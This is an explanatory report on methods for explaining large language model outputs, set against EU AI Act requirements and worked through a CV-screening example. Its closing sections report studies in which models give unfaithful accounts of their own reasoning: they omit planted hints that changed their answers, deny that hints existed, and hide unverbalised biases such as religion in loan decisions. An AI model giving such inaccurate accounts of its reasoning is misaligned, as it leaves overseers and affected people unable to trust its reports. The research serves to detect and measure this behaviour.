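# Explaining large language model outputs: which methods need access to the model's internals, and what the EU AI Act asks of deployers

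## Language models, access to them, and what counts as an explanation

A large language model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that has learned from very large amounts of text how to produce, summarise, translate or assess text. Organisations increasingly use such models to help make decisions about people, for instance when sorting job applications. People affected by these decisions may reasonably want to know the reasons for them. The European Commission writes in *AI Act*, its overview of the EU's main law on AI, that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, and that this can make it difficult to tell whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged, for example in hiring.

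How fully someone can explain a model's output depends partly on how much of the model they can see. Some methods require only sending text to the model and reading its output, which any customer of a commercial programming interface (API) can do. Others use the numbers inside the model, which most customers of commercial models can't access.

### A CV, a score and a rejected applicant

Suppose an employer receives four hundred applications for one job and screens them with a tool bought from a software vendor. The tool sends each CV, with the job description and a scoring rubric, to a language model developed by a third company, and the model returns a score from 0 to 100. A recruiter opens the thirty or so CVs with the highest scores and rejects the rest. One rejected applicant, who scored 41, writes back to ask why.

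EU law has names for these parties, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the official definitions. The vendor is the provider of the tool, because it developed an AI system and markets it under its own name. The employer is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority and for non-personal purposes. The company behind the language model is also a provider, but of a "general-purpose AI model", meaning a model that can do a wide range of tasks and that others can build into their own products. The applicant is an affected person, a term that Article 3 uses but does not define. If the employer built the tool itself on someone else's model, it would be both provider and deployer, because it would be putting the system into service under its own name.

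The AI Act is the EU regulation that governs AI systems according to the risk of their use. Among permitted uses, the strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, and point 4(a) covers systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates" (reproduced in Springlex, 2024).

The tool stays on that list even though the recruiter can ignore its score. The European Commission's draft examples of high-risk systems include a nearly identical tool, which scores and ranks CVs for recruiters who can override it. The Commission classes it as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision. A tool that only organised the contents of CVs into a searchable database would not be high-risk. The EU has amended the Act to postpone the high-risk rules for Annex III systems, which now apply from 2 December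 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026.

### From text to probabilities

Before a language model can process a CV, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the model converts that number into a vector, a long list of values. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Most current models are transformers, in which an "attention" step in each layer carries information between positions in the text, so the vector for "2021" can pick up information from the words "left" and "employer" a line earlier. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a progressive transformation of the data into more abstract representations.

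Activations are all the numbers the network computes as it processes an input, so a different CV produces different activations. Weights are the strengths of the connections between the network's units. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every CV the tool processes.

At the end of the stack the model computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

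$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to choose the next one.

In the CV case, suppose the model has reached the place where the score goes and each two-digit number is a single token. It might give "41" a probability of 0.46, "38" 0.22 and "45" 0.13, with the rest spread over other numbers. Programmers usually work with the logarithms of these figures, called log-probabilities, which are about −0.78 for "41" and −1.51 for "38". If the tool draws at random from this distribution, the same CV would get a number other than 41 in more than half of all runs, so chance may be part of the answer to "why 41 and not 45?" A tool that always takes the most probable token removes this randomness,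 but the recruiter still sees only one number and not the probabilities of the others.

Training sets the weights in stages. In pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the predictions are wrong. Post-training then refines the model, for example by training it further on a specialised dataset or by rewarding outputs that human raters prefer. Many recent models also learn in this phase to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. That text feeds back into the model, so it can influence the score that follows without accurately describing how the score arose.

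Bengio and colleagues also distinguish a model from a system, the finished product that combines a model with other components. The vendor's tool is a system because it also has a component that extracts text from PDF files, a prompt, and perhaps a filter. If the extraction step dropped page two of the applicant's CV, that error explains the 41, and studying the language model won't reveal it.

### Who can see what

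The usual terms for levels of access to a model come from software security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI to support the claim in its title. It focuses on outside auditors, but the levels apply equally well to vendors and deployers.

With black-box access, a person can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, most commonly the probabilities of the output tokens. The amount of access varies widely within this category. Casper and colleagues place "de facto white-box" access at the end closest to full access, where outsiders may run any analysis they like on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights. White-box access is full access to weights, activations and gradients. A gradient measures how much an output would change if one number, in the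 input or inside the network, changed very slightly.

Outside-the-box access is access to information about how a model was made and how people use it, such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results. It is on a separate scale from white-box access, since someone can have all of a model's weights and know nothing about its training data. In Casper and colleagues' comparison of techniques, white-box access alone does not permit an evaluation of the data or the development method.

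A company's access to a model depends on which model it chooses and who runs it. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its provider's application or API. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a company can run it on its own machines or pay a hosting firm to run it and use that firm's API.

| Arrangement | What the customer can normally see | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
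| Closed model, provider's API | Outputs; token probabilities for some models and settings | Black-box, sometimes grey-box |
| Open-weight model, hosting firm's API | Outputs; token probabilities if the host returns them; the weights, by separate download | Black-box or grey-box through the API; white-box on a downloaded copy |
| Open-weight model, own machines | Weights, activations, gradients | White-box |

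The first row is marked "sometimes" because log-probabilities are the one piece of internal information that closed APIs have commonly offered, but their availability now varies by model and settings. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference warns that the supported settings differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. In the developer-forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed*, a contributor quotes the error message to expect from the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Another user, in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, obtained log-probabilities by switching reasoning off, but got an empty list when the request required output in a fixed data format. This would be a problem for a CV scorer, because a vendor would want a fixed format for a column of scores. On Google's forum, J_Kvt reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*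 that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. These are individual users' reports about particular models, and a provider can change the behaviour at any time, so a vendor should test the exact model and settings it plans to use before it promises an explanation method that relies on probabilities.

Customers can also fine-tune some closed models through the API, which means training the model further on their own data. Fine-tuning changes the weights without revealing them.

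The arrangement in the middle row also has a limitation. A hosting firm may run a compressed version of the model or add its own instructions. An analysis of the downloaded weights then describes a slightly different system from the one that scored the CV. A vendor in that position would need the host's exact configuration to analyse the same system.

Developers who publish a model's weights seldom give much outside-the-box access as well. Bengio and colleagues place release practices on a spectrum, where well-known models such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 sit at the point where the developer publishes the weights. A few models, such as BLOOM, are further along because their developers also released data and training code. In its strict sense, "open source" refers to models at that end of the spectrum, although people disagree about exactly which components it requires.

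All of this concerns whoever operates the model, which in the CV case is the vendor. The employer sees a score on a screen. It has black-box access to the tool and may be unable to read the prompt, let alone alter it. If the vendor replaced a closed model with an open-weight one, the employer would see no more than before unless the vendor passed on some information.

### Three questions inside one

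"Why did it give me a 41?" can mean quite different things, and an answer to one version of the question is easily mistaken for an answer to another. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that three research communities have grown up around three versions of the question. Each community starts from a single output, which the paper writes as $f(x)$ for an input $x$, and scores a different kind of thing that may have contributed to it. These scores are called attributions.

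One version of the question is which parts of the input mattered. Answering it means assigning importance scores to tokens, or to longer stretches of text such as one entry in the applicant's work history. The answer might be that an eighteen-month gap between jobs lowered the applicant's score and an engineering degree raised it. Black-box access is enough for this, because the vendor can edit the CV and run the model again. Those with access to gradients can also use them. The input also includes the job description, the rubric and the vendor's prompt. If the prompt contains the words "prefer continuous employment", the gap counted because a person at the vendor decided that it should, and an explanation that covers only the CV would miss this.

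Another version of the question is what computation produced the output. Here the scores go to components of the network, which may be neurons, layers, or circuits (groups of components that do a job together). An answer might be that certain neurons become active when a CV has a gap, and that suppressing them raises the CV's score. Finding this out requires white-box access or its de facto equivalent. The applicant may have little use for this kind of answer, but the vendor might. Knowing that the gap mattered does not show whether it affected the score directly or through something else, such as an internal representation of parental leave. That difference could matter a good deal if the applicant alleges discrimination.

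The remaining version asks what in training made the model behave this way. The scores go to training examples. The most direct method is to remove one example, train the model again without it, and see how far the output moves:

$$\psi_j(x) = f(x) - f_{-j}(x)$$

where $f_{-j}$ is the model trained without example $j$. For a large language model this is hopeless as a practical procedure. It takes one full retraining per example, and Bengio and colleagues put a single pre-training run at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Zhang and colleagues review cheaper approximations, among them influence functions, which estimate the effect of leaving an example out from gradients and so avoid the retraining. But they require the training data as well as the weights, and most developers of open-weight models have not released theirs. For most vendors, then, the training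 question has no answer at the level of individual examples, whichever model they choose. There is one important exception. If the vendor fine-tuned the model on an employer's past hiring decisions, the vendor has that dataset and can at least examine it for a habit of turning down people with gaps.

All three answers could be correct about the same score of 41, but none can replace another. "The model learned from biased data" may be true without telling the applicant which line of the CV lost them the interview, and "the gap lowered your score" doesn't explain why the model penalises gaps.

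### Faithful and plausible explanations

A recruiter who receives an explanation along with a score cannot tell from reading the explanation whether it describes how the model actually produced the score. In *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, Herrera (2025) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the internal process by which the model reached its result, and plausible if its audience finds it understandable, intuitive and convincing. Language models are very good at producing fluent reasons, so an explanation's plausibility is no evidence that it is faithful.

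Suppose the tool prints "Limited experience of managing projects" under the applicant's score of 41. This is a self-explanation, text in which a model states the reasons for its own output. The recruiter finds it sensible, since the job involves managing projects and the CV mentions only one. The vendor then tests changes to the CV, running each version several times to average out the randomness in the draw. When it adds three years of project management, the score stays at about 41. When it restores the original CV and closes only the eighteen-month gap, the score rises to about 58. The printed reason was plausible and also true of the applicant, a property that Herrera calls truthfulness and distinguishes from plausibility and faithfulness. But it was unfaithful as an account of what produced the 41, and an applicant who relied on it might spend a year acquiring experience that would not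 have changed the score.

The vendor needed only black-box access for that check, which is better at disproving an explanation than confirming one. A score that doesn't change when the stated reason is removed is good evidence against the explanation. If the score had risen with the added experience, the vendor would have learned that project management has some influence, but the gap, which the explanation didn't mention, could still have had more.

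## Explaining an output by changing the input

The vendor discovered the effect of the career gap by editing the CV and running the tool again. All explanation methods that need only black-box access build on this technique. They differ in which edited inputs they send to the model and how they turn the resulting scores into an explanation.

### Eight versions of one CV

Another applicant's CV has three segments: a degree (D), relevant experience (E) and a note about a career gap (G). The tool gives it 62 points, below the pass mark of 70. To find out why, the vendor scores every version that keeps some of the segments and deletes the rest.

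| Segments kept | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| D | 60 |
| E | 65 |
| G | 45 |
| D and E | 80 |
| D and G | 52 |
| E and G | 50 |
| D, E and G | 62 |

The quickest method is to delete one segment at a time from the full CV. Without the degree, the score falls from 62 to 50, so the degree is worth 12 points. Experience is worth 10, and the gap note is worth −18 because the score rises to 80 without it. This takes four queries and anyone can follow it. But if a CV mentions the same qualification in two places, deleting either mention may not change the score, and the method then assigns zero points to each even though the qualification affected the score.

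The table also contains interactions, which are effects that segments have only in combination. On its own, the gap note lowers the score by 5 points, from 50 to 45. It lowers the score by 15 in a CV that also has experience and by 18 in one with both experience and a degree, so no single number can describe its effect in all three cases.

### Local surrogate models

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits such an imitation around a single input. For a text, LIME deletes random sets of words, runs the model on each damaged copy, and gives more weight to the copies that stay closest to the original. It then looks for the weighted sum of words that best predicts the outputs, using only as many words as a reader can take in.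 Leaving that limit aside, it chooses the coefficients $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\Big(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2$$

Here $z$ is one edited copy, $z_i$ is 1 if the copy keeps segment $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $f(z)$ is the model's output, and $\pi(z)$ is the weight for closeness.

If the weight halves with each deleted segment, the eight scores above give 11.3 for the degree, 11.7 for experience and −13.7 for the gap note. The weighted sum predicts 62.9 for the full CV instead of 62, because it can't reproduce the interactions between segments.

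Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to expose a flaw in a program that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The program was right for 94% of the posts held back for testing, so most people would have trusted it. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues also warned that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. They suggested measuring how well the simple model fits the sampled outputs and telling the user the result, which would take a vendor almost no extra work.

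### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to model outputs under the name SHAP. Imagine building the CV from nothing by adding the segments in a random order, and noting how much the score moves when each one arrives. A segment's Shapley value is its average movement over all possible orders:

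$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ segments, $S$ is a set of segments already in place, and $v(S)$ is the CV's score when it contains only those segments. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the segments in $S$ come before segment $i$.

The gap note comes first in a third of the orders and then costs 5 points. In a sixth of them it follows only the degree and costs 8 (from 60 to 52), and in another sixth it follows only experience and costs 15. In the remaining third it comes last and costs 18. So

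$$\phi_G = \tfrac{1}{3}(-5) + \tfrac{1}{6}(-8) + \tfrac{1}{6}(-15) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-18) = -11.5$$

The same calculation gives 11 for the degree and 12.5 for experience. The values for all the segments add up to 12, the difference between the full CV's 62 points and the 50 points for a CV with none of the segments.

That exact accounting is one reason for SHAP's popularity. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions: the attributions add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's usual settings break the first or the last condition.

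Meeting the conditions doesn't make SHAP the right answer to every question, though. The methods so far have used the same eight scores and arrived at three different rankings:

| Method | Degree | Experience | Gap note | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one segment | 12 | 10 | −18 | Gap note |
| LIME, weight halved per deletion | 11.3 | 11.7 | −13.7 | Gap note |
| SHAP | 11 | 12.5 | −11.5 | Experience |

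All three calculations are correct. Deletion shows how this CV's score would change if one segment were removed. SHAP averages over CVs, most of which contain much less than the applicant's, and the gap matters less in those. A recruiter who read −11.5 as the gap's effect on this CV would expect it to score 73.5 without the gap, but the model gives it 80.

### Counterfactual search

An applicant who missed the pass mark by eight points may care more about what would have changed the result than about how the score breaks down. A counterfactual explanation describes such a change. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a bank that refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, but would have approved it at £45,000. Because this explanation refers only to inputs and outputs, people can produce and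 understand it without knowing how the model works internally. The EU's Court of Justice has since indicated that an explanation of this kind may satisfy data-protection law.

In the table, only the version of the CV without the note about a career gap reaches 70. The explanation is therefore that the CV failed with 62 points because of the note, and would have scored 80 and passed without it.

A real search is harder, since the vendor can replace and add text as well as delete it. Shortening the gap to six months might also lift the score over 70, as might another year of experience. Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change that alters the outcome, but they leave open how to measure its size, and there is no formula for deciding whether deleting a line is a smaller change than adding a year of work. They suggest offering several different counterfactuals and considering which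 facts the person can actually change. Our applicant can remove the note from the CV but can't undo the gap itself, so the explanation may be more useful as grounds for a complaint than as advice.

People also tend to read more into a counterfactual than it contains. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant with $4,000 in her account who learns that she would have got the loan with $14,000. She will naturally assume that $15,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and has saved the money. With a complex model, either assumption can be false. The paper proposes that providers attach a card stating the range within which a counterfactual holds. For the CV tool, the vendor could at least score the CV with gaps of three, six, nine and twelve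 months before telling anyone that a six-month gap is short enough.

Search programs may also find different counterfactuals for the same person on different runs. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rate common methods from 1 to 5 on several properties. They give DiCE, a widely used counterfactual program, 5 for naming only features that influence the output but 1 for stability, partly because it starts from random points. LIME also gets 1 for stability, and SHAP gets 4. These ratings are the authors' own judgements from the literature and compare the methods only with one another.

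### The cost in queries

A CV with $n$ segments has $2^n$ versions, so testing them all takes 8 queries for three segments and 1,048,576 for 20. At one query per second, 20 segments would take twelve days for one applicant, and a real CV may well have more.

The usual solution is sampling. The vendor can draw random orders instead of going through all of them. With 20 segments, a hundred orders take about 1,900 queries and give an estimate of each Shapley value, which becomes more accurate as more orders are drawn. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP needs fewer queries for similar accuracy. Like LIME, it fits a weighted sum to a sample of edited versions, but it weights the versions so that the sum's coefficients come out as Shapley values. It gives the empty and the complete input infinite weight, which forces the sum to match the model exactly at both.

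Another approach uses the fact that most combinations of segments add no effect of their own. The eight scores in the example follow exactly from a starting value of 50 and six effects: +10 for the degree, +15 for experience, −5 for the gap note, +5 for degree and experience together, −3 for degree and gap, and −10 for experience and gap. All three together add no further effect. This list is arguably a better explanation than any of the attributions above, because it shows that the gap note lowers the score mostly by reducing the benefit of experience.

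Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) found in *SPEX* that a small number of such interactions largely determine the outputs of language models, and designed a method to locate them without trying every combination. SPEX chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. Each important interaction causes a distinctive pattern of rises and falls in the output across the masked versions, and a decoding algorithm identifies the words involved from that pattern. The method can handle inputs of about 1,000 words or sentences, while earlier methods for finding interactions could handle only around 20.

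Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *ProxySPEX* that SPEX still needs about 20,000 queries for an input with 100 features. They noticed that when three or four words interact, smaller groups of the same words usually interact as well. In two tasks, more than 80% of these smaller groups were also among the strongest interactions. Decision trees are good at learning such nested patterns, so ProxySPEX queries the language model on randomly masked versions of the input, trains a set of small decision trees to predict the model's outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. It matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the queries. The experiments used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ queries for an input with $n$ features. For a CV in 20 segments that would be roughly 170 to 690, although every input in the experiments had at least 60 features.

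Both papers measure an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how well it predicts the model's output when random parts of the input are missing. They express this as $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. SHAP's sum reaches 0.89 on the three-segment CV. It did far worse on the long texts in these experiments, where Butler and colleagues report values below zero. ProxySPEX beat the best simple sum by about 15% to 25% on average. But random masking typically removes half of the text, so a method could score well by describing how the model behaves on such incomplete text, without being accurate about CVs that resemble the applicant's.

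SPEX also fails if many interactions are important. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that the method transfers easily to other models because it needs no access to their internals, but that researchers have tried it on only a handful of datasets. None of the datasets in the two papers involved hiring.

### Randomness, broken text and long answers

LIME and SHAP date from when most models turned a row of figures into a number, always the same number for the same row. Applying them to language models creates several difficulties that the original papers didn't need to address.

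Because the model samples its output at random, the scores of two versions of a CV may differ by two points purely by chance. If repeated runs of the same CV had a standard deviation of four points, the vendor would need about 32 runs of each version for a two-point difference to reach the usual threshold of two standard errors. That multiplies every query count above by 32.

Log-probabilities can make the repetition unnecessary. If the API returns the probabilities of "41", "38", "45" and the other likely scores, the vendor can calculate the average score from a single query. Probabilities can also show effects that don't appear in the printed score. For example, an edit might lower the probability of "41" from 0.46 to 0.35 but leave it the most likely number, so a tool that always prints the most likely number would show no change.

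However, the forum reports on the GPT-5 series and recent Gemini models showed that customers can't count on getting log-probabilities from the newest closed models, especially with reasoning switched on. Log-probabilities would also help less with reasoning on. Each run would produce different reasoning and therefore different probabilities for the final score, so the vendor would still have to repeat the runs.

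Deleting words also makes the result harder to interpret. In its original form, SHAP averages the output over the values a feature might have had, given the others, rather than deleting the feature. That is feasible for a table of incomes and ages, but nobody can list everything that might have stood in a CV in place of "MSc in mechanical engineering". In practice, methods for text cut the words out or mask them, so the model scores a CV that no applicant would send. A low score for a CV without the degree line may reflect the missing degree or a document that looks incomplete. A vendor can instead replace the line with plausible text, such as a lower qualification in the same field, but the result then depends on the replacement. An explanation such as "Your degree added 12 points" therefore needs to state what the degree was compared with.

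Sometimes the output isn't a number in the first place. If the tool writes a paragraph about each candidate, every edit to the CV will produce a somewhat different paragraph, and the methods need a single value to work with. Kang and colleagues keep the original paragraph fixed and measure how probable the model finds it after each edit:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\, x_S)$$

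The original answer consists of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, and $x_S$ is the edited input. If the answer becomes much less probable when a sentence is removed from the input, that sentence supported it. Measuring this requires an API that returns the probability of text the customer supplies, not just log-probabilities for the tokens the model has just generated. A customer with neither kind of API can use a cruder method and measure how similar in meaning the new answer is to the original. Kang and colleagues note that methods such as TextGenSHAP save queries on long inputs by scoring large blocks of text first and then dividing them into smaller ones.

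Methods described as black-box may need grey-box access in practice. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a closed model, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model chose the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to both instances of the word "trolley". SPEX attributed them to the combination of both instances with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle and not to the altered one. To get this result, Kang and colleagues needed the model's internal score for the answer "true". Using outputs alone would have required many repetitions.

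### What an attribution cannot establish

Even perfect SHAP values, computed with unlimited queries, may not show whether a slightly shorter career gap would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP values may be no help at all with questions of this kind.

Their theorem applies to any method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. Linear means that if the model is just a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP satisfies both conditions. It also depends on how the model behaves on baseline inputs that may be far from the applicant's, and the proof exploits this. Take any behaviour of the model near the applicant's CV, and any attribution you like. By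 adjusting the model far away from the CV, one can construct a model that has both. So there are two models with an identical attribution for the gap, and a shorter gap raises the score in one and lowers it in the other. For any test based on the attribution alone,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

and tossing a coin does equally well.

The theorem is about worst cases, and it assumes a model flexible enough to take the shapes the proof needs, which neural networks generally are. Attributions might be more reliable on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of several tabular and image datasets and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of small changes to a feature. SHAP performed close to random guessing. LIME and gradient-based methods could do better on simple tables, but they were no better than chance on images. Bilodeau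 and colleagues did not test language models, but their recommendation to decide exactly what you want to know and then query the model about that still applies. For example, a vendor who wants to know the effect of a twelve-month gap should score a CV with a twelve-month gap.

Counterfactuals come from direct queries, so they avoid this problem, but they have a related one. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an explanation adds to what someone already knows. An explanation rules out some of the models that could have produced the applicant's score of 62. The paper calls it informative if the remaining models are, as a group, less complex than before, measured by how well the group could fit random noise (its Rademacher complexity). If complexity doesn't fall, the explanation has excluded some models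 without narrowing down how the model behaves in general.

By this standard, counterfactuals are uninformative if all one knows about the model is that it is differentiable, and SHAP values are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. Counterfactuals become informative if the output can't change faster than some known rate, and SHAP values do if the trees are shallow. The provider can also add information by vouching that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Günther and colleagues conclude that without such additions, explanations of this type are meaningless for complex models, and they find it hard to imagine that these explanations could satisfy the AI Act's right to an explanation.

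That conclusion seems too strong for some purposes. The proofs concern tables of numbers, and "uninformative" refers to the model's behaviour in general. However complex the model is, this CV still scores 62 with the gap note and 80 without it. That may be enough for an applicant who wants to challenge the decision, but one who wants to know how to do better next time needs more, because the next CV will be different.

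Researchers have shown that providers can manipulate both LIME and SHAP. Both methods rely on edited inputs that look unlike real ones, so a model can behave differently on them than on real applicants. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that a provider doesn't even need to tamper, because no explanation is uniquely correct and it can choose one that the affected person has no way to contest. With the three-segment CV, for example, an employer who preferred not to discuss career gaps could simply quote the SHAP values, which are accurate and show experience having the largest effect. Outsiders are best protected if they can run edited CVs with realistic text through the same tool without revealing which ones are tests.

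### Searching for influences nobody suspected

All of these methods require someone to decide which parts of the CV to change. The vendor tested the career gap because it was visible in the CV and seemed a plausible cause. An influence stays hidden if nobody thinks to test it, and it may also stay hidden if the model never mentions it in its written reasoning.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. Their procedure sorts a set of applications into ten groups and shows three from each to a language model, without any of the decisions. The model suggests attributes that might affect decisions, such as gender or the formality of the writing. For each attribute, a language model then writes pairs of applications meant to differ only in that attribute, and a further check discards pairs in which something else has changed. The model under test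 decides on both applications in each remaining pair.

The test uses only the pairs in which the two versions received different decisions. If the attribute has no influence, each version should be accepted about equally often in these pairs. A standard statistical test (McNemar's) shows whether the imbalance is too large for chance. The researchers tightened the threshold to allow for the number of attributes tested. They also had a language model read the reasoning in these pairs, and excluded any attribute that appeared in the reasoning as a ground for the decision in more than 30% of cases. They call the remaining statistically significant influences unverbalised biases, using "bias" for any systematic influence, fair or unfair.

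The study covered seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and three tasks: 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. In hiring, five of the seven models invited women to interview at rates 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points higher than men, but their outputs did not mention this preference. Five models also favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people, by 2.7 to 5.1 points. One model, QwQ-32B, favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, though the job description mentioned no languages. In the loan task, three models favoured applicants who appeared more proficient in English.

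Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejection, but said good credit outweighed the same ratio in the approval. It did not mention religion in either case. Across all 2,500 applications, belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points.

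To test the procedure, the researchers instructed a model to be biased and either hide the bias or state it openly. The procedure detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly set aside all 40 open ones. The individual results from the main study are less certain. A third of the biases it reports have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. Peculiarities of the applications could also partly explain the direction of an effect, and all the CVs were for a single software engineering job, so the preference for women may not extend to other occupations. The consistency of the results is harder to dismiss, because every gender bias across all three tasks favoured women and every racial or ethnic bias favoured the minority group.

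Effects of this size matter to an employer. With 400 applicants, a shift of 3 to 5 percentage points would mean 12 to 20 more invitations if everyone had the favoured attribute than if nobody did. The effects are less useful for explaining any one rejection, because most applicants would get the same decision either way. A rejected applicant who suspects such an influence needs a test on their own CV, with only that attribute changed and enough repeat scores to rule out chance. The employer can run the wider search through the tool's ordinary interface if the vendor allows test applications. The search covers only attributes that a person or model has thought of, but the employer can add others, starting with any that applicants have complained about.

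## Explanations the model writes about itself

Asking a model to explain its score takes one request instead of hundreds, and the answer comes in plain language. The CV tool's stated reason for the 41, limited experience of managing projects, was a self-explanation of this kind, and it proved unfaithful. Researchers have tried since at least 2023 to measure how often self-explanations are unfaithful, but they still disagree about what the measurements prove.

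### Before or after the score

A model writes from left to right, so if the tool prints "41" and then a reason, the reason can't have influenced the score. The reason could still be accurate, since the same weights process the same CV. But the model is justifying a score it has already printed, and it would probably justify a 75 just as fluently.

Reasoning written before the answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought, can affect the score because it feeds back into the model. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses such text as a possible log of a system's thoughts, but only for systems that use it to reason. A vendor can therefore change the kind of explanation by changing the output format. A "reasons" field can influence the score only if it comes before the "score" field. Reasoning models often produce both kinds of explanation, with long reasoning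 before the score and a short justification for the reader after it.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's account of its own reasoning can be unfaithful partly because a transformer does many computations in parallel, while a written argument can follow only one of them. Researchers who traced the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 found that it used something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" alongside a more exact calculation. The model, however, described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying.

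A model may also be able to reach the same answer in several ways. If it still answers 12 after someone deletes the true step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why √144 is 12, the answer didn't depend on that step.

### Planting a hint

Nobody can look up the real reason for a model's answer, so researchers create one. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint almost certainly caused the switch, and the explanation ought to mention it. The result is a simple proportion:

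$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose explanation mentions the hint}}{\text{all switched answers}}$$

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the prompt contained worked examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter for the new question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the explanations always left out the pattern and gave detailed reasons for whichever option the model had picked.

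Those models had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two models that had such training, adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from two standard exams. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that, in these tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that the reasoning is complete. Further training on answering correctly raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases from earlier work where the reasoning stated that the question contained no hints, although a hint had demonstrably affected the answer.

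Young repeated the test on a much larger scale, with 498 questions and 12 reasoning models that he classes as open-weight. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Seed-1.6-Flash may not be open-weight, because its size is undisclosed and anyone can count the parameters of a model they can download. Without it, the lowest rate is 56.3%. Model size explained very little of the variation in rates.

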